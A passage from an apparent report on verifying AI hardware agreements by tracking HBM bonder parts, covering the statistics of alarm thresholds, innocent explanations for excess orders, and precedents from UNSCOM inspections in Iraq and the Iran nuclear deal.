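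where A is the alarm level, D is the declared output, σ is the standard error of the estimate, and k depends on how many false alarms the monitor will accept. For a 5% chance of flagging an honest plant in any year, k is 1.64. For a 1% chance, it is 2.33.

The table compares two standard errors. The error can be about 10% after a year's calibration at the same plant, if nothing there changes. An error of 40% is realistic when the monitor has to use part-life figures from suppliers or other plants.

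| Chance of flagging an honest plant in a year | Alarm level with a 10% error | Chance of flagging the plant that makes 1.3 million | Alarm level with a 40% error | Chance of flagging the plant that makes 1.3 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 1.11 million | 95% | 1.49 million | 37% |
| 5% | 1.18 million | 84% | 1.93 million | 16% |
| 1% | 1.26 million | 62% | 2.54 million | 5% |
| 0.1% | 1.36 million | 32% | 3.44 million | Under 1% |

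The excess usually stands out with a 10% error but not with a 40% error, because any threshold low enough to catch the plant would then also flag a large share of honest ones. For the monitor to have a 95% chance of catching a cheat and a 5% chance of a false alarm, the plant would have to make 1.39 times its declared output with a 10% error, or 3.7 times with a 40% error.

Even the better estimate would often miss a plant that kept its undeclared output small. A plant that declared one million stacks and made 1.15 million would set off the 1.18 million alarm in only about 40% of years. If changes at the plant raised the standard error to 14%, the chance of catching the larger excess at the 5% level would fall from 84% to 59%.

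The monitor also has to consider how many of its alarms are likely to be real. Suppose plants cheat by 30% in one year out of ten, and the monitor tests 100 plant-years at the 5% level. An estimate with a 10% error would produce about eight correct alarms and four or five false ones. With a 40% error, there would be fewer than two correct alarms and still four or five false ones, so about three-quarters of the alarms would be wrong.

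Repeated alarms don't necessarily make the case stronger. If the monitor's figure for nozzle life is 30% too high, a plant that correctly declares 1 million stacks a year will appear to make 1.3 million every year.

An alarm should therefore lead to an inspection rather than an accusation. Where inspectors already have access, a follow-up visit takes little effort, so the monitor could use the 1.11 million level even though it would then question one in six honest plants each year. Cameras and cycle counters measure a declared plant's activity more directly than parts orders do, but the plant's staff might tamper with these devices, whereas the staff can't alter a foreign supplier's sales records.

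### Innocent explanations

In the example, the plant should have used 57 nozzles, but the monitor counts 74. Four innocent causes could produce the same count. The table compares them with hidden output, assuming a 70% stacking yield unless a row gives another figure. Base dies are useful here because every stack has exactly one, regardless of how many memory dies it contains.

| Explanation for 74 nozzles | Bond cycles | Base dies used | What inspectors should find |
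|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 hidden stacks | 14.9 million | 1.86 million | About 560,000 failed stacks |
| Stacking yield fell to 54% | 14.9 million | 1.86 million | About 860,000 failed stacks |
| New product: 60% of stacks are now 12-high | 14.9 million | 1.43 million | 12-high stacks in the shipments |
| Design change: nozzles now last 154,000 cycles | 11.4 million | 1.43 million | Nozzles that wore out early |
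| Early buying | 11.4 million | 1.43 million | 17 unused nozzles in the stores |

Early buying is the easiest explanation to check, since counting the stock will confirm it or rule it out. If the monitor has already done a proper material balance, the estimate will exclude the 17 nozzles.

A design change is a little harder to identify. If the bonders' cycle counters show 11.4 million cycles, the nozzles are wearing out faster and the plant isn't making more stacks. Inspectors who don't trust the counters can check the wafer supply. At the yields that Wang and colleagues assume for CXMT, an extra 3.4 million bond cycles would need about 17,000 more memory wafers, which are much harder to hide than 17 nozzles. Inspectors can also check heater orders, which a change in the nozzle alone shouldn't affect.

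A new product with more layers per stack raises the number of bond cycles without raising the number of stacks. Inspectors can sample several shipments and count the layers, then compare the number of base dies with the declared output. If the new product changes the die size instead, orders for the old nozzles should stop.

A fall in yield is the hardest explanation to distinguish from cheating. The cycle counts, wafer supply and number of base dies would be the same in both cases, and only the final test results and the failed stacks would differ. If a plant claims that its yield fell to 54%, it should be able to show inspectors about 300,000 more failed stacks than it would have if it were hiding output. Inspectors would need to test a sample, in case some of the "failed" stacks worked. If the plant had already crushed them, nobody could confirm its explanation, so an agreement should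 require plants to keep failed stacks and worn nozzles until inspectors have counted them.

Several of these changes can happen together. A plant that moves to 12-high stacks will probably have a lower yield at first, buy spare nozzles for the new product and run many trials. A monitor should expect a mismatch whenever a plant changes products, so a product change is also a good time to hide output.

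### Orders from an unknown buyer

An undeclared plant gives the monitor no declaration to compare with its estimate. A hidden plant would use about 17 nozzles a year to make 300,000 stacks. If the monitor saw only national totals, it couldn't distinguish those 17 from error in its estimate of everyone else's purchases. But if it saw that a supplier had shipped them to a company with no declared bonder, it would know the order needed explaining, even without knowing part life, yield or stack height, because it would have expected no orders from that company.

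As a rough example, suppose that in a given year a hidden plant has a 50% chance of placing an order that the monitor can see, and an innocent unknown buyer has a 2% chance. The order is then 25 times as likely if there is a hidden plant, and a monitor who had thought there was a 5% chance of one would raise that to 57%. By comparison, an alarm at the 5% level is about 17 times as likely from the cheating plant as from an honest one if the estimate has a 10% error, and only about three times as likely if the error is 40%.

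The 50% and 2% are assumptions, and they would be very different for other parts. An order for a nozzle that fits an HBM die is much more informative than a collet order from an unknown buyer, which would mean almost nothing.

A buyer of such nozzles may still be innocent. It could be a distributor holding them for a declared plant, a university studying bonding, or a bonder maker testing a new machine. The monitor would first ask the supplier for the drawing and delivery address, and the state for an explanation, and then try to visit. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes how the US State Department already checks buyers of American arms in this way under its Blue Lantern programme. The department can check before it grants a licence, before the goods leave and after they arrive.

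Wasil and colleagues also propose searching customs data for AI hardware. They write that a sudden surge in imports, far beyond the known needs of declared sites, would indicate a violation. That conclusion is too strong for bonder parts. A declared plant may only be stockpiling them, so a surge is a reason to count the parts it has in storage.

The absence of unexplained orders is only weak evidence that no hidden plant exists. On the assumptions above, a year without such orders would lower the monitor's estimate of the probability of a hidden plant from 5% to about 2.6%. A state could also have the declared plant buy the parts and pass them on, in which case the excess would appear in the declared plant's orders. People who work in the industry may be a better source of evidence in such cases. Scher and Thiergart think interviews and whistleblower programmes are likely to work for checking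 claims about chip production.

### Iraq's missing growth medium

The closest precedent comes from Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to verify that it did. Four years later, Iraq still admitted only to a small biological research programme with ten staff. UNSCOM (1995) explained in a report on 10 April why it didn't believe this.

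Much of the evidence concerned growth medium, the nutrient mixture in which laboratories grow bacteria. In 1988, an Iraqi state import agency bought nearly 39,000 kg of it. Iraq said the medium was for diagnostic tests in hospitals, but by its own figures hospitals used less than 200 kg a year, so the purchase would have lasted them almost two centuries. The manufacturer guaranteed the medium for only four or five years, in which time hospitals could have used about a tonne.

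The type of medium and its packaging didn't fit hospital use either. Growth medium spoils quickly once opened, so hospitals usually get it in packs of 0.1 to 1 kg, but Iraq had imported it in drums of 25 to 100 kg. The agency had bought only a few types, which suited the production of anthrax and botulinum toxin, and had left out those that hospitals used most.

Iraq called the purchase a one-off mistake, but UNSCOM had information that Iraq bought more medium in 1989 and 1990, and it found other large packages in the country. Meanwhile, Iraq's health ministry kept placing its usual small orders, even buying a few kilograms of two types only months after the state agency had bought 2¼ tonnes of them.

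UNSCOM could account for about 22 tonnes, which were still in storage. The other 17 tonnes were missing. Iraq said it had sent them to hospitals in 1989 and that rioters had destroyed all of them, along with the paperwork, after the war. It also said it had sent none to areas without riots, such as the Baghdad region. It had not resupplied the hospitals that lost their stock, although it had plenty left. Iraq produced documents to support its account, then admitted it had "recreated" them.

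UNSCOM also had evidence from suppliers. One confirmed that Iraq had tried to order virulent strains of anthrax, which Iraq denied. Iraq had given false information about where it would install a fermenter (a tank for growing bacteria) and equipment spare parts, which were really for a site called Al Hakam.

The inspectors had evidence besides the import figures. FAS's *UNSCOM and the Iraqi Biological Weapons Program*, a digest of UN documents, describes a review in autumn 1994 that tried to draw up a material balance for growth medium and equipment. Inspectors then interviewed more than 50 Iraqis and confronted the government in February 1995, but it denied everything. In April, UNSCOM concluded that there was a "high risk" that Iraq had used some of the purchases to make biological weapons agents. UNSCOM's *Ninth report of the Executive Chairman of the Special Commission* (1995), dated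 20 June, repeated this and added that other governments had supplied more supporting documents.

On 1 July 1995, Iraq admitted that it had had an offensive biological weapons programme, but denied putting the agents into weapons. On 4 August it declared new figures for growth medium, and the inspectors strongly suspected it had adjusted them to explain the missing tonnes. UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events* records that General Hussein Kamel, who had been responsible for the weapons programmes, left for Jordan on 8 August. Nine days later, Iraq withdrew the declaration and admitted filling bombs and missile warheads with the agents. By October it had declared at least 19,000 litres of concentrated botulinum toxin and 8,500 litres of anthrax (UNSCOM, 1995).

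The mismatch was therefore good evidence that a programme had existed, but it did not show how much the programme had made. UNSCOM (1996) found that estimates based on growth medium or equipment capacity far exceeded the amounts Iraq had declared, even after its admissions. UNSCOM (1999) still could not draw up a biological material balance because there was "no firm basis for either side" of it.

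The remaining gaps also didn't show that Iraq was still producing weapons. Iraq had secretly destroyed weapons and records in 1991, so it couldn't prove that the weapons were gone. *Observations and Lessons Learned*, by UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, calls proving a negative "a recipe for enduring difficulties and unending inspections". It also says that monitoring gave assurance that chemical weapon production had ended in 1991. An honest HBM plant with poor records could face the same problem, which is another reason to settle in advance what evidence it must keep.

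### Which Iraqi conditions hold for bonder parts

The biggest difference is the size of the mismatch. Iraq bought almost 200 times as much growth medium as its hospitals used in a year, and no plausible error in the hospital figures could explain that. A declared HBM plant that makes 30% more than it reports buys 1.3 times the parts its reported output requires. The Iraqi case is a better guide to orders from an unknown buyer, or from a state that says it makes no HBM, because their legitimate need is close to zero.

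The drums and types of growth medium that Iraq bought pointed to large-scale production. Similarly, the die size on a nozzle drawing or the thickness of a roll of film can point to HBM. Film expires much sooner than growth medium, so a buyer would find it harder to explain a large purchase of film as a reserve. That excuse would be more plausible for nozzles than for film.

UNMOVIC (2005) counted more than 200 foreign suppliers to Iraq between the mid-1970s and 1990. A monitor of bonder parts would have fewer to ask, at least for film and heaters. According to the Washington Institute, an American think tank, most governments of Iraq's suppliers were at first reluctant to share sensitive and potentially embarrassing information, but did so as they came to trust UNSCOM to keep it confidential. Korean and Japanese firms would probably want similar assurances of confidentiality before sharing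 their ledgers.

From October 1996, both Iraq and the governments of its suppliers had to notify the UN of relevant imports. A similar rule for bonder parts would let the monitor compare two records of each delivery, though a determined state could still keep deliveries out of both. In 1995, UNSCOM found that Iraq was ordering missile equipment through middlemen and front companies and, in most cases, falsely claiming to have bought it inside Iraq. UNSCOM (1995) reported in December that Jordan had intercepted a large shipment of missile components bound for Iraq. Iraq denied having tried to buy them but later acknowledged that some were already in the country. That one shipment was evidence of continuing work on long-range missiles that Iraq had not declared.

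The monitor would probably not have UNSCOM's powers. The Security Council imposed UNSCOM's inspections after a war, and UNMOVIC thought the right to go anywhere at any time was unlikely to be a model for other agreements. UNSCOM used that access to install cameras, which recorded Iraqi staff running missile equipment they had orders to stop using. A state that joined an AI agreement voluntarily might allow such cameras at its declared plants but refuse searches elsewhere.

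Even with those powers, inspectors needed more than import records to uncover Iraq's work on the nerve agent VX. In its review of the case, UNMOVIC (2005) credits procurement data with revealing large purchases of the ingredients, but the inspectors also relied on documents, interviews with scientists, information from defectors and help from former suppliers.

Local production of bonder parts would weaken the method, as local production of growth medium could have done in Iraq. The Iraq Survey Group (2004), which searched the country after the 2003 invasion, found that Iraq had decided in the 1990s to develop and make its own growth medium. The group found no direct evidence that Iraq used this medium to make anthrax after 1991, but import records would not have shown whether it did.

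### Iran's centrifuge rotors and bellows

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, formally the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, instead required Iran to declare its stock of two centrifuge parts for 20 years. These were rotor tubes, which spin uranium as a gas to enrich it, and the flexible bellows that join sections of the rotor in some designs. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could count and number these parts and monitor the machines Iran used to make them. The deal gave the IAEA the job of verifying Iran's nuclear commitments, and Albright and Stricker (2017), in *Analysis of the IAEA's Eighth Iran Nuclear Deal Report*, date that work from 16 January 2016.

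Inspectors tracked Iran's centrifuge rotors to stop it from building centrifuges in secret, not to calculate how much uranium it had enriched. A rotor stays in its machine and keeps working, more like a bond head than a nozzle, so the number of rotors indicates capacity. Inspectors could number every bond head in the same way and check that none had gone to an undeclared plant, but this wouldn't measure throughput.

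Nozzle production would be harder to monitor than rotor tube production, which needs specialised machines, such as those that stretch metal into thin cylinders or wind carbon fibre. Heaters are closer to rotors in this respect. However, there would be far fewer bonder parts to monitor than centrifuge parts. Iran had about 6,000 centrifuges of its basic model operating in August 2021, with thousands more in storage, according to Iran Watch's *Beyond the IR-1*, while a plant making a million stacks a year might have eight bond heads.

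The Iranian count also depended on continuous access. Iran stopped applying the measures in February 2021 and removed the IAEA's cameras in June 2022, and the agency later said it no longer knew how many rotors and bellows Iran had. A similar gap in access would do more damage to a count of nozzles, because a plant needs so few of them.
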